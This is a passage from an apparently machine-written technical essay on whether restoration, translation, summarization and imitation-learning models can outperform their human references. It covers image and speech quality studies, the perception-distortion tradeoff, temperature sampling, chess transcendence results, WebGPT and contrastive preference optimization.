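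The models in these tests also had different input from those in translation and summarization. A translation model gets the source text and never sees the reference, but in most of the studies where restoration beat the reference, the model received the reference itself and tried to improve it. People usually preferred the improved version. In listening tests where the model had only a damaged copy, the originals did better.

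### How researchers make ground truth

To train a super-resolution model, researchers shrink ordinary photographs, often add blur, noise and compression, and have the model reconstruct the originals. The original photograph counts as ground truth even if it has flaws. *Human Guided Ground-truth Generation for Realistic Image Super-resolution* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from DIV2K, a common training dataset, where enhanced versions of a photograph have clearer details than the original.

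Deblurring needs a sharp and a blurred picture of the same moment, which one camera can't take at once. In *Beyond the Ground Truth*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2025) explain that deblurring datasets take their ground truth from video frames, which often contain slight camera shake or moving objects. The frames in GoPro, a well-known dataset filmed with action cameras, also tend to be noisy because the cameras used a fast shutter, which freezes movement but lets in little light.

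To make a reference image for denoising, researchers photograph the same scene many times and average the shots. Averaging $n$ shots divides random noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so 100 shots reduce it to a tenth. But if the camera or anything in the scene moves between shots, the average is blurred. Ryou and colleagues used an automatic metric to score the averaged images in SIDD, a dataset of smartphone photographs, and found high levels of blur.

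### 242,316 labels for enhanced photographs

Chen and colleagues tested whether people prefer enhanced photographs to the originals. They trained four enhancement models to undo mild noise and blur, using ordinary photographs as the targets. Then they ran the models on 1,600 undegraded photographs: 800 from DIV2K, 400 from free image sites and 400 they took with phones.

The researchers cut patches of 512 by 512 pixels from the results and dropped those that were mostly smooth or that the enhancement had changed little. That left 20,193 groups, each with one original patch and four enhanced versions. Sixty volunteers did the labeling, with three assigned to each group, and marked each enhanced version as better than, similar to or worse than the original. The dataset is called HGGT.

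| | Better than original | Similar | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 242,316 labels | 72.7% | 21.0% | 6.3% |
| Majority of three volunteers | 78.7% | 18.2% | 3.1% |

Counting ties as half a win, the enhanced versions have a win rate of 83%. Without ties, it is 92%.

In 57% of the groups, the majority preferred all four enhanced versions to the original. If the five images had been equally good and the ratings random, the original would have come last only 20% of the time. The preference was also fairly consistent across the four models. Volunteers labeled the outputs as better 64% to 78% of the time, depending on the model.

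The test was not blind, however, because the original always appeared on the left of the screen and the enhanced versions on the right, in random order. A slight preference for one side couldn't produce 11 "better" labels for every "worse" one. But volunteers who know that an image is enhanced may expect an improvement, and may call a tiny difference "better" instead of "similar". The 73% is therefore probably too high, even if the enhanced versions do look better overall.

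Removing the little-changed patches also raised that figure. If the researchers had removed as many patches as they kept, and volunteers would have called all of the removed ones similar, including them would have lowered the "better" share to 36% and the "worse" share to 3%. The ratio between the two shares would have stayed the same, so the win rate without ties is less sensitive to the removal than the headline percentage is.

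The instructions matter most for interpreting the result, because Chen and colleagues trained the volunteers to judge sharpness, noise, detail and artifacts, not the content of the image. Volunteers spent about 23 seconds on each group, or less than six seconds per enhanced version. If a model had replaced a blurred brick wall with a sharp but different pattern of bricks, a volunteer following the instructions would have called it better. Many of the versions that volunteers rejected contained false details, but those details looked wrong. Volunteers may also have overlooked some distortions, as viewers did in the study by Molodetskikh and colleagues.

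Half of HGGT's photographs come from DIV2K, but Chen and colleagues don't give separate results for them, so HGGT is also not an audit of any one dataset. If the phone pictures were much worse than the DIV2K ones, the combined figure would overstate how often DIV2K's references lose.

### The same question with random positions

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) fixed the problem of position when they built a larger dataset, DiffIQA, for *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment*. (Du Chen is the first author of both studies.) They cut 29,868 patches from photographs and made six new versions of each with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise step by step. Participants saw an original and one new version side by side, in random order, and said whether the left image was worse than, similar to or better than the right one. They could answer without knowing which was the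 original.

The 240 participants gave 537,624 labels. They judged the new version better in 40.9% of cases, similar in 15.9% and worse in 43.2%. Excluding the "similar" labels, they preferred the new version 48.6% of the time.

This is far below HGGT's 92%, but the difference doesn't measure the effect of blinding. Chen, Wu and colleagues wanted images of every quality, so they randomly degraded some originals before enhancing them, added noise inside the model and varied the number of steps. An audit would have used the best settings throughout. The result still confirms that originals can lose often when they aren't shown in a fixed position, even when some of their rivals are deliberately poor.

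Participants took 3.4 seconds per comparison on average, which is long enough to notice blur or noise but hardly long enough to check whether the letters on a distant sign have changed. Like HGGT, DiffIQA measures how good an image looks.

### Why looking better can mean being less accurate

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that accuracy and realism conflict in restoration. If a damaged photograph shows a digit that could equally well be a 3 or an 8, a model that minimizes average error will draw a gray smudge halfway between the two. The smudge is never very wrong, but it doesn't look like a real digit. A model that produces realistic pictures has to draw a sharp 3 or a sharp 8, and will be wrong half the time.

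The squared error can be calculated for one pixel that is white (1) in a 3 and black (0) in an 8. The smudge gives the pixel a value of 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25. A realistic picture gives it a value of 0 or 1. If that value is chosen at random, the squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5, twice the error of the smudge.

Blau and Michaeli define distortion as the average difference between the restored image and the original. They define perceptual quality by how closely the restored images, taken together, resemble real ones. If $p_X$ is the distribution of real images and $p_{\hat X}$ that of restored images, an ideal observer who has to say whether an image is real will be right with probability

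$$p_{\text{success}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

Here $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same, in which case the observer can only guess, and 1 when they don't overlap.

They then showed that whenever the damage has destroyed information, a stricter limit on distortion either worsens the best achievable realism or leaves it unchanged. This holds for any measure of distortion, so a more sophisticated measure than pixel error can reduce the conflict but not remove it. For squared error, they also proved that perfect realism never requires more than double the minimum error, as in the example of the two digits.

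On Blau and Michaeli's scale, the best possible output is indistinguishable from a real photograph, so no output can score higher than one. But raters who choose the image they like better may prefer a picture that is cleaner than any camera would produce. This difference matters when applying Blau and Michaeli's work to reference audits.

Distortion also measures an output's distance from the reference, not from the scene. If the reference is noisy, an output without the noise is further from the reference but closer to the scene. A large difference from a poor reference therefore doesn't prove that a model invented something. Testing for that requires checking details whose true form is known.

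### Checking text and faces

Ryou and colleagues carried out such checks on reference images they had enhanced. Their method makes three sharper versions of each reference with a super-resolution model, then mixes them with the original by frequency, taking the coarse structure mostly from the original and the fine detail mostly from the sharper versions. They set the strength of the enhancement to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixing helps because super-resolution alone could do obvious damage. In one example, it distorted a man's face, hands and shirt pattern, but the mixed version was almost free of these faults.

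Ryou and colleagues ran a user study in which 70 participants each saw 25 random images from GoPro, compared the original ground truth with the enhanced version, and chose the one that seemed the better restoration of the blurred input. They report a significantly higher preference for the enhanced version. They don't mention hiding the labels or randomizing positions, so the study is weaker evidence than a blind comparison. Participants could have used the blurred input to notice a changed color or a missing object, but not a wrong letter if that letter was unreadable in the input.

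For text, the researchers took 83 samples, labeled the words by hand, and had software read both versions. Precision, the share of the software's characters that were correct, rose from 91.3% to 92.9%. Recall, the share of the true characters that it found, rose from 91.0% to 92.5%. For faces, they used software that scores how similar two faces are. All 566 enhanced faces passed 0.5, the usual threshold for treating two faces as the same person, when compared with the originals, and the average score was 0.91.

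These results make gross invention unlikely, but they don't rule out smaller changes. With 83 samples, a gain of 1.5 percentage points in text recognition could be due to chance. People can label a word by hand only if they can read it, so the test can't cover the text where a model has to guess the most. Face-matching software is designed to recognize a person despite different lighting or expressions, so it may miss altered skin or eyes. Neither the text test nor the face test covers leaves, fabric or brickwork.

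Ryou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the strength setting, because reference-free metrics are a poor guide to fidelity. At strong settings, colors shifted and some content changed, but scores on MUSIQ, one of these metrics, still rose. Enhancing a deblurring model's output raised its MUSIQ score from 46.5 to 64.6 at a setting of 0.3, and to 69.8 at 0.9. The researchers had trained the enhancement to raise scores on several reference-free metrics, including MUSIQ, so the increase is not independent evidence of quality.

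### A metric that allows for a bad reference

Chen, Wu and colleagues used DiffIQA to train A-FINE, a reference-based metric that can give an output credit for improving on its reference. For a reference $x$ and an output $y$, it computes

$$D(x,y) = F(x,y) + e^{k(N(x)-N(y))}\,N(y)$$

$F$ measures how much the output differs from the reference in structure and texture. $N$ measures how unnatural an image looks by itself, and $k$ is a constant learned in training. Lower values are better for all three scores.

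The exponential term sets the weight on naturalness, with a lower $N$ meaning more natural. With $k = 1$, if the reference's $N$ is 2 lower than the output's, the weight is about 0.14 and the score depends mostly on agreement with the reference. If the output's $N$ is 2 lower, the weight is about 7.4 and the reference has little effect on the score.

Relaxing the comparison with the reference makes sense if the reference is blurred and the output is a faithful, sharper picture of the same scene. But the metric also does this when an output looks more natural because the model has invented convincing detail. The training labels can't correct this, because participants judged only perceived quality.

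Ryou and colleagues' results suggest that this weakness is real. For the same deblurring model, the A-FINE score improved from 36.9 without refinement to 15.7 at a refinement strength of 0.3 and 4.9 at 0.9. The strongest setting thus got the best score, although the researchers warn that strong settings increase the risk of false detail. A-FINE can show that an image looks better than its reference, but a team that cares about accuracy also needs checks like those for text and faces.

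### When a model outscores its clean reference

In HGGT and the other studies above, the enhancement models started from the reference. In *OmniVR* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the model had only a damaged copy. OmniVR restores the picture and sound of old films together. To test it, the researchers artificially damaged 71 modern clips of people talking, restored them, and scored both the restored clips and the clean originals with reference-free metrics.

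| Metric | Clean reference | OmniVR | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | 67.49 | 71.17 | OmniVR |
| TOPIQ | 0.623 | 0.673 | OmniVR |
| MANIQA | 0.477 | 0.487 | OmniVR |
| BRISQUE (lower is better) | 25.48 | 24.75 | OmniVR |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.558 | 0.543 | Reference |
| NIQE (lower is better) | 4.03 | 4.11 | Reference |
| DNSMOS (speech) | 2.47 | 2.70 | OmniVR |

Lu and colleagues don't consider this an improvement on the ground truth. They point out that such metrics give high scores to images that look clean, whether or not they match the scene, and that their reference clips were of only moderate quality. The references also contain artifacts from the video compression used to store them, which may lower their scores and which OmniVR's output doesn't have. They measure fidelity instead with metrics that compare the output with the reference.

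By those measures, OmniVR recovered a good deal but far from everything. LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look (0 means no difference), fell from 0.65 for the damaged clips to 0.28 for the restored ones. The typical pixel error improved much less, from about 39 to 33 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 (converted from the published figures). Wrongly guessed colors may explain part of the smaller improvement, because the artificial damage had removed the color from 37 of the 71 clips.

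The average similarity between restored and original faces was 0.88, but 6% of frames scored below 0.4, the threshold for being the same person. In the restored clips, text-recognition software agreed with the reference on 87% of on-screen characters, compared with 71% in the damaged clips. On badly damaged film, the model sometimes gave people waxy skin. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the restored color of a black-and-white film as historical evidence.

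Their reasons don't show that viewers would prefer the references. If the references have visible compression flaws, the restored clips might look better but be less accurate. Twelve people compared OmniVR with other methods, but only on archive films that have no clean reference, so no one in the study compared restored clips with references.

The metrics' scores also depend on technical choices. Lu and colleagues shrank all the videos to 640 by 480 pixels before scoring them, which raised OmniVR's MUSIQ score from 64.07 at full size to 71.17. This increase of 7.1 points is almost twice OmniVR's lead over the reference.

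Automatic speech scores can mislead in the same way. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026), researchers adjusted cleaned-up speech until several automatic metrics predicted higher listener ratings. Eleven listeners then compared three adjusted versions with the unadjusted speech, and on average rated none of them higher. OmniVR's lead in DNSMOS, which also predicts listener ratings, might therefore be inaudible.

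### Speech that beat the original recording

The experiment with eleven listeners was a MUSHRA test, which can't show that restored speech is better than the original. The hidden original averaged 99.9 out of 100, which confirms that the listeners could recognize it but not that they preferred it.

In *Miipher-2*, Karita, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) ran a test in which the original recording could score worse than the model's output. Miipher-2 is a Google DeepMind system that cleans up speech recordings so that developers can train speech generators on them. It predicts the acoustic features of a clean recording, then synthesizes an entirely new waveform from them. The researchers applied it to 500 samples from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings that developers use as training targets.

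They recruited 388 listeners, who heard the original and the restored version side by side, with left and right swapped at random so that position couldn't explain a preference. Listeners compared the quality of the two samples on a scale from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). The restored speech averaged 1.21 against the original, a little more than "slightly better", with a 95% interval of about 1.08 to 1.34. In separate ratings from 1 to 5, the restored speech scored 3.46 and the original 2.81.

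The restored speech was less faithful, though. Speech-recognition software made errors on 13.2% of words in the originals and 14.9% in the restored versions. The error rate also rose in all 12 other languages that Karita and colleagues tested. In French, for example, it rose from 15.6% to 19.4%. The software may handle synthetic speech less well, but the model may also have blurred or changed some sounds. A speech generator trained on such recordings could learn to mispronounce words, because the transcript would no longer match the audio.

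Miipher-2 also changed the speaker's voice. On a similarity scale where 1 is identical, the restored voice scored 0.74 against the original. Another restoration system scored 0.95 but didn't noticeably improve the sound. Part of the difference comes from noise in the original recording that Miipher-2 removed. Karita and colleagues reported higher similarity when they compared restored speech with clean recordings. Still, a listener who is asked only about quality has no reason to mark down a slightly different voice.

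Originals did better in tests where restoration began with a damaged copy. In *VoiceFixer* (2022), listeners gave clean speech an average of 3.95 and the system's restored speech about 3.63. Speech synthesized from the clean recording's own features scored 3.74, so some of the loss came from the synthesis itself. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that such averages aren't comparable between separate listening tests, so these scores can't show whether the clean speech in the *VoiceFixer* test was better than the LibriTTS originals.

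*Stochastic Restoration of Heavily Compressed Musical Audio using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) reports a similar result for music. Restoration roughly doubled the ratings of heavily compressed MP3s, at 16 and 32 kilobits per second, but the restored versions were still rated only about half as highly as the high-quality versions. At 64 kilobits per second, listeners rated the MP3s about as highly as the originals, and the restored versions slightly lower. The paper suggests that off-putting artifacts, such as drum sounds absent from the original, may explain weak ratings, because a single artifact can spoil an eight-second excerpt.

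Both systems date from 2022, and a current one might do better, but the difference in starting point will probably still matter. Miipher-2 had the whole original recording, including its flaws, and had learned what clean speech sounds like from about 3,000 hours of studio recordings. VoiceFixer and the music models had to replace sound missing from their input, and the listeners compared the result with recordings that still had that sound.

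## Whether imitation limits a model to the quality of its references

T5 and BART scored above the CNN/DM references although both had learned by copying references from that dataset. This conflicts with the common claim that a model can't become better than the people it imitates. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which collects practical lessons from reinforcement learning, argues for this limit, and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) notes that imitators aren't generally meant to outperform the expert. Every flaw that an audit finds will limit the model if the claim holds, but some flaws may do little harm if it doesn't.

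### A perfect imitator wins half the time

The claim is true in an ideal case. The log-likelihood loss is lowest when the model's output distribution equals that of the references. Suppose training reaches this minimum. For an input $x$, let $Y$ be the reference and $\hat{Y}$ an answer drawn at random from the model's distribution. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing:

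$$P(\hat{Y} \text{ beats } Y \mid x) = P(Y \text{ beats } \hat{Y} \mid x)$$

Leaving ties aside, the two probabilities add up to 1, so each is 50%. This is true whatever the raters prefer. If they favor long answers, for instance, the model's answer is as likely as the reference to be the longer one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a related result about average quality. Suppose $k$ people write the references, and each is equally likely to have answered any given input. If $R(f_i)$ is the average quality of person $i$'s answers, the perfect imitator $\hat{f}$ has

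$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that imitates its references is as good as their average writer, and so never better than the best one. Copying one excellent translator and four mediocre ones produces a mostly mediocre model.

The result changes if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a legal translator gets 90% of legal sentences right and 50% of medical ones, and a medical translator does the reverse. On an even mix, each is right 70% of the time. If each wrote 90% of the references in their own field, a perfect imitator would be right 86% of the time (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50%). It would be more accurate than either translator but only as accurate as the references, so its win rate against them would still be 50%.

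A win rate reliably above 50% must therefore have another cause. The model might give its most likely answer instead of a random one, use knowledge from pretraining, or learn from a second signal such as human preferences.

### Choosing the most likely answer

Developers control how random a model's answers are with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which reshapes the probabilities:

$$p_\tau(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

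At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it almost always gives the most likely answer.

Suppose the references for some kind of input are right 80% of the time, and the remaining 20% is split evenly among four mistakes. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and each mistake 0.05. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it is right 80% of the time, but this rises to 98.5% at a temperature of 0.5 and 100% at zero. The references contained enough information to identify the right answer, although no single writer was always right.

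Shared mistakes behave differently. The table counts ties as half a win, and treats any two flawed answers as equally bad.

| References | Random answer: right | Random answer: win rate | Most likely answer: right | Most likely answer: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right, mistakes scattered | 80% | 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 40% right, 60% with the same omission | 40% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| All with the same omission | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

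In the middle row, choosing the most likely answer makes the model worse than its references, because a flaw that is common in the references then appears in every model answer. In the last row, the model learns the omission and repeats it at any temperature. Its win rate is 50%, so an audit that compared the references only with this model would miss the omission.

The right answer needs more support than any single mistake, but not a majority. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, on texts about fictional people and places. The texts came from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had 20% of the facts right and made mistakes independently of the others. When the model gave its most likely answer, it was right over 80% of the time. When its answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, it was right about as often as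 a single expert.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions. They found that, in that case, a model needs training data from experts in different fields who write mostly about what they know. With enough such experts, their model was almost always right even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

Shared mistakes cause a similar problem in majority voting. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that a vote picks the right one approaches zero as the number of votes grows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Mixing references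 written by several models therefore won't necessarily cancel out their mistakes.

The toy case is too optimistic for translations and summaries, for two reasons. First, most inputs have only one reference, so the "vote" takes place among references for similar inputs, and the model has to recognize the similarity. Second, good answers can be worded in many ways. If 80% of references are right but are split equally among ten wordings, each of those wordings has a probability of 8%. If the other 20% all contain the same mistake in the same words, that mistake is the most likely answer. Models write token by token, so whether they actually produce the mistake depends on where the wordings diverge.

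Stiennon and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this method helps with summaries. They took pairs of Reddit summaries from the same supervised model and checked how often labelers preferred the one the model had rated more probable. Labelers preferred it 59% of the time for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 54% for one with 6.7 billion, which makes probability a weak guide to quality. The more probable summary was the longer one in fewer than 30% of pairs, so choosing by probability also favored shorter summaries.

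The supervised Reddit models produced better summaries at very low temperatures than at higher ones, so the researchers used a temperature of zero for their final tests. Even so, the largest supervised model lost more comparisons with the references than it won. In practice, training doesn't reach the ideal minimum loss, and the model's own mistakes can outweigh the ones that cancel out.

### Chess models that outplayed the people they copied

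Chess suits this method better because most positions have only a few good moves and players can't express the same move in different words. Zhang and colleagues trained small models (50 million parameters) on human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model's training data to games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from the record of the game so far, which didn't include the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

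At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. Neither reached that level at a temperature of 1, as the derivation predicts. The gain came largely from a minority of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

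The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player isn't just a careless 2000 player. Stronger players' remaining mistakes would then come from things most of them don't understand, so a vote couldn't correct them. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose.

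That explanation is plausible, but it rests on three datasets and mostly on common positions. The first two models reached about the same level despite different training data, so 1500 may be the limit for a network of this size that has to follow the game without a board. The researchers also point out that they showed only the removal of errors and have no evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of human experts in this way.

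### What pretraining can add

A pretrained model was trained on far more text than its fine-tuning references, so it may spell better or have learned more facts than the people who wrote them. This helps only because fine-tuning stops before the loss reaches its minimum. At the minimum, the model would reproduce the references' distribution, including spelling mistakes, regardless of what it had learned before. Fine-tuning is often short; for example, Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models on each reference once.

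T5 outscored the CNN/DM references by 0.38 points, the clearest case in the researchers' study of an imitator outscoring its references. Length doesn't explain the lead, but copying from the articles may explain part of it. By their measure of shared two-word sequences, 69% of T5's text followed the article, compared with 37% of the references' text.

A model that copies from the article avoids one of the references' main faults, adding facts from elsewhere. Such facts differ from one reference to the next and can't be predicted from the article, so the model gives each a low probability. The other main fault, leaving out a key point, has a cause that the references share, because the highlights appeared under a headline. But the researchers examined 143 comparisons and attributed a heavy loss to this fault in only 13. If most references include the key point, the most likely summary probably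 will too.

However, the researchers' own model with 6.7 billion parameters was trained on the same references and scored slightly below them. T5 was larger, with 11 billion parameters, and differed in architecture and pretraining. It also used beam search, which tracks several partial answers at once to find a more probable complete answer. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Imitation can therefore produce a better score than the references, but it doesn't always.

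BART's result has the same ambiguity. *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* treats reference quality as the normal upper bound for a model and credits pretraining for BART's higher score. But BART also used beam search, and its summaries had to be at least 55 tokens long, which could have prevented some omissions. Evaluating a version of BART without pretraining, or sampling from the same model at a temperature of 1, would test whether pretraining explains the score.

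### A second signal from human preferences

Human preferences can help a model surpass its references because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. They first fine-tuned it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, mostly on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers. For each new question, the largest system wrote 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

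Raters preferred these answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half, and to unselected answers from the same model 68% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these figures imply that raters would prefer the unselected answers to the demonstrators' only about 37% of the time. On this estimate, imitation alone left the model well below its references, and it surpassed them only because of selection.

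OpenAI likewise credits human feedback, noting that the model had learned from the same kind of demonstrations that it beat. Nakano and colleagues wouldn't expect imitation alone to win more than 50% of comparisons with the demonstrators, although they allow that it might if it made the model less noisy than they were. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the model's score on the reward scale by only about 0.13, which corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons with the model trained on half as many. If that trend continued, the model would need about 16 times as many demonstrations, or nearly 100,000, to reach 50% against the demonstrators.

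Comparing the system with the demonstrators is fairer than comparing it with Reddit users, who had never seen the criteria, because the demonstrators had instructions very similar to the raters'. The system won 69% of the time against the forum's highest-voted answers, though that comparison used different raters and simpler instructions. The system still had one advantage over the demonstrators, because its reward model was trained on comparisons made under the same procedure as the final test.

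A second signal can come from automatic tests instead of people. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) trained smaller coding models to copy solutions from Claude, Codex and Grok. On basic Python problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 76.7% before this training and between 69.3% and 74.0% afterward, depending on which model it copied. On competition problems, copying all three lowered the score from 5.9% to 2.9%. Rewarding code that passed automatic tests raised it to 7.4%, with a peak of 8.8% in a longer run.

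The percentages for the competition problems are consistent with a test of 68 problems. If that was the number, the student solved four before training, two after imitation, and five or six after training with rewards. These counts are too small to establish the size of either effect. The drop on the basic problems is better evidence that training on references from a stronger model can make a competent student worse, because it occurred with every teacher and also in a student with 32 billion parameters.

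### Deblurring models and their blurred targets

The best evidence for a limit comes from images. Ryou and colleagues compared eight deblurring models on GoPro, whose target photographs are often slightly blurred. The models differed widely in design, but their MUSIQ scores all fell between 44.3 and 46.5. The researchers concluded that the quality of the targets sets an upper bound for the models.

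Similar scores alone don't prove this, since the models might share some other weakness. A stronger test is to change only the targets. Ryou and colleagues took FFTformer, the model with the highest MUSIQ score of the eight, and fine-tuned it on their enhanced versions of the GoPro targets. Its score rose from 46.5 to 60.5, so the model could produce sharper-looking images than its original targets had taught it to. Since they tuned the enhancement partly on MUSIQ, some of the 14 points may reflect features that viewers wouldn't notice.

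The usual training loss for images helps explain which flaws survive. A model that minimizes squared error does best by predicting the average of the targets that fit its input:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x\,]$$

Suppose each target is the true scene plus random noise that averages to zero and that the model can't predict from its input. The noise then cancels out in the average, so the prediction can be cleaner than any target, without any change of temperature. But averaging doesn't remove blur. If camera shake blurs one target to the left and another upward, their average is still blurred.

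Squared error also causes blur when the model is uncertain about a detail, as with the smudged digit. But four of the eight models used diffusion, which can generate sharp detail, and on average they scored no higher than the other four. This suggests the blur in the targets was at least part of the problem.

### Telling scattered flaws from shared ones

Nakano and colleagues distinguish between false statements that the training objective rewards, even with unlimited data, and those that a model makes because it falls short of the objective. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 promised seven years of bad luck, a superstition that its training text had presumably repeated many times. More imitation of the same text would make that answer more likely, not less. The same distinction applies to flaws in references:

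| Flaw in the references | How it usually varies | Likely effect on an imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and careless slips | Differ from one reference to the next | Mostly disappear at low temperature |
| Random noise in photographs | Differs from one target to the next | Averages out under squared error |
| Facts absent from the source | Details differ, but the habit may be shared | Disappear if rare, but become inventions if common |
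| Key point left to the headline | Shared among references written for the same page layout | Copied wherever most references do it |
| Slight blur | Present in many targets | Copied |

Facts in a reference that are absent from the source are easy to misjudge, because a model can learn the habit of adding them even when the facts themselves vary. If 70% of the headlines in a dataset end with a day that the article doesn't mention, the model's most likely headline will also end with a day, often the wrong one. Adjudicators should therefore record that a reference added a day, as well as which day it added.

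Reading one reference per input shows how common a flaw is, but not whether writers share it on the same inputs. A team can find out by getting a second answer to some of the inputs whose references are flawed, from writers of the same kind with the same instructions. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that such a writer makes a given mistake on input $x$. The share of second answers that repeat the mistake is then

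$$P(\text{second flawed} \mid \text{first flawed}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p(x)]}$$

Suppose 30% of references leave out a key point. If the risk is 30% on every input, 30% of the second answers will leave it out too, and a model that gives its most likely answer should usually include it. But if all the omissions come from three eighths of the inputs, where writers leave the point out 80% of the time, then 80% of the second answers will repeat the omission. The model will probably learn to omit the point on those inputs, even though most references in the dataset include it. A repeat rate well above 50% is a sign that a model trained to imitate the references will copy the flaw.

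If the original writers are no longer available, the team can train a small model on the references and have adjudicators read its most likely answers to new inputs. The adjudicators should count the same flaws as before, separately for each kind of input. If the references leave out the key point 30% of the time and the model does so 5% of the time, training is averaging out the flaw. If the model leaves it out at least as often as the references do, it has either copied the flaw or is too weak to find the key point. Repeating the test with a stronger model can help distinguish the two, because a stronger model should make fewer omissions due to weakness but not fewer of those learned from the references.

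## Changing the training data or the objective when references lose

Shared flaws are the most worth acting on because a model will probably copy them. Depending on what the audit found, a team can change the training answers or change the loss so that it no longer treats every reference as correct.

| Audit result | Option |
|---|---|
| References win, or their flaws are scattered slips | Keep them |
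| Most flaws come from one origin or fit a simple rule, and plenty of data remains | Filter |
| References share a flaw that an editor can fix without starting again | Rewrite |
| A model's answers win on fidelity too, and make few mistakes repeatedly | Replace |
| Neither side wins consistently, or the losing answer is usually only slightly worse | Train on preferences |

In the invented audit of 400 items, replacing every reference with the model's output would improve 212 and worsen 148, according to the raters, for a net gain of 64. Replacing only the 116 or so references that adjudicators would find flawed would improve about 95 and worsen about 15, for a larger net gain of about 80 with far fewer changes.

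But adjudicators can't read a training set of 100,000 references, so a team needs another way to find the flawed ones. Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, drops the examples with the highest loss during training, which should catch many of the headlines with invented details. It can also drop an excellent reference that happens to be unusual. Any filter can also skew the data. If writers mostly fail on long documents, removing their flawed references leaves the model with few long documents to learn from.

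A good win rate is not enough to justify replacing human references with a model's outputs. Suppose 20% of the human references contain a mistake, but each writer makes different ones, while the model makes the same mistakes every time on 10% of inputs. The model's outputs would probably win the audit. But a second model trained on the human references could average out most of their mistakes when sampled at low temperature, while one trained on the first model's outputs would learn most of its repeated mistakes. Adjudicators should therefore check whether the replacement answers repeat the same mistakes.

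### Contrastive preference optimization

Xu and colleagues chose the last option in the table. Their two reference-free metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, had scored translations by ALMA and GPT-4 above the FLORES-200 reference on 54% to 79% of sentences into English and 35% to 49% out of English. They thought fine-tuning on the better translations was insufficient because it wouldn't teach a model to avoid translations that are good but slightly flawed. Their method, contrastive preference optimization (CPO), is a form of *preference optimization*, which raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones.

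The training data covers ten translation directions, to and from English for five languages, with 2,009 sentences per direction. Each sentence has three candidate translations: the reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. The researchers averaged the two metrics' scores, took the highest-scoring candidate as the preferred translation and the lowest as the rejected one, and ignored the third. The reference was apparently the preferred translation for 17% to 27% of sentences, depending on the language, compared with the third expected if all three candidates had been equally good.

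The English references in FLORES-200 are the original texts, so whenever one lost the comparison, CPO trained the model to avoid a sentence that an English speaker had written. Sometimes the reference lost because of a mistake in the translated source.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

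Here $y_w$ is the preferred translation, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant that Xu and colleagues set to 0.1. The first part falls as the preferred translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The second part is the ordinary imitation loss, with the preferred translation as its target.

Suppose the model gives the preferred translation a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −15. The first part of the loss is then −log σ(−0.5), or 0.97. If training moves these values to −15 and −25, this part falls to 0.31. But it would also be 0.31 at −40 and −50, where the preferred translation is far less likely than at the start. The second part of the loss prevents this because it would rise from 20 to 40.

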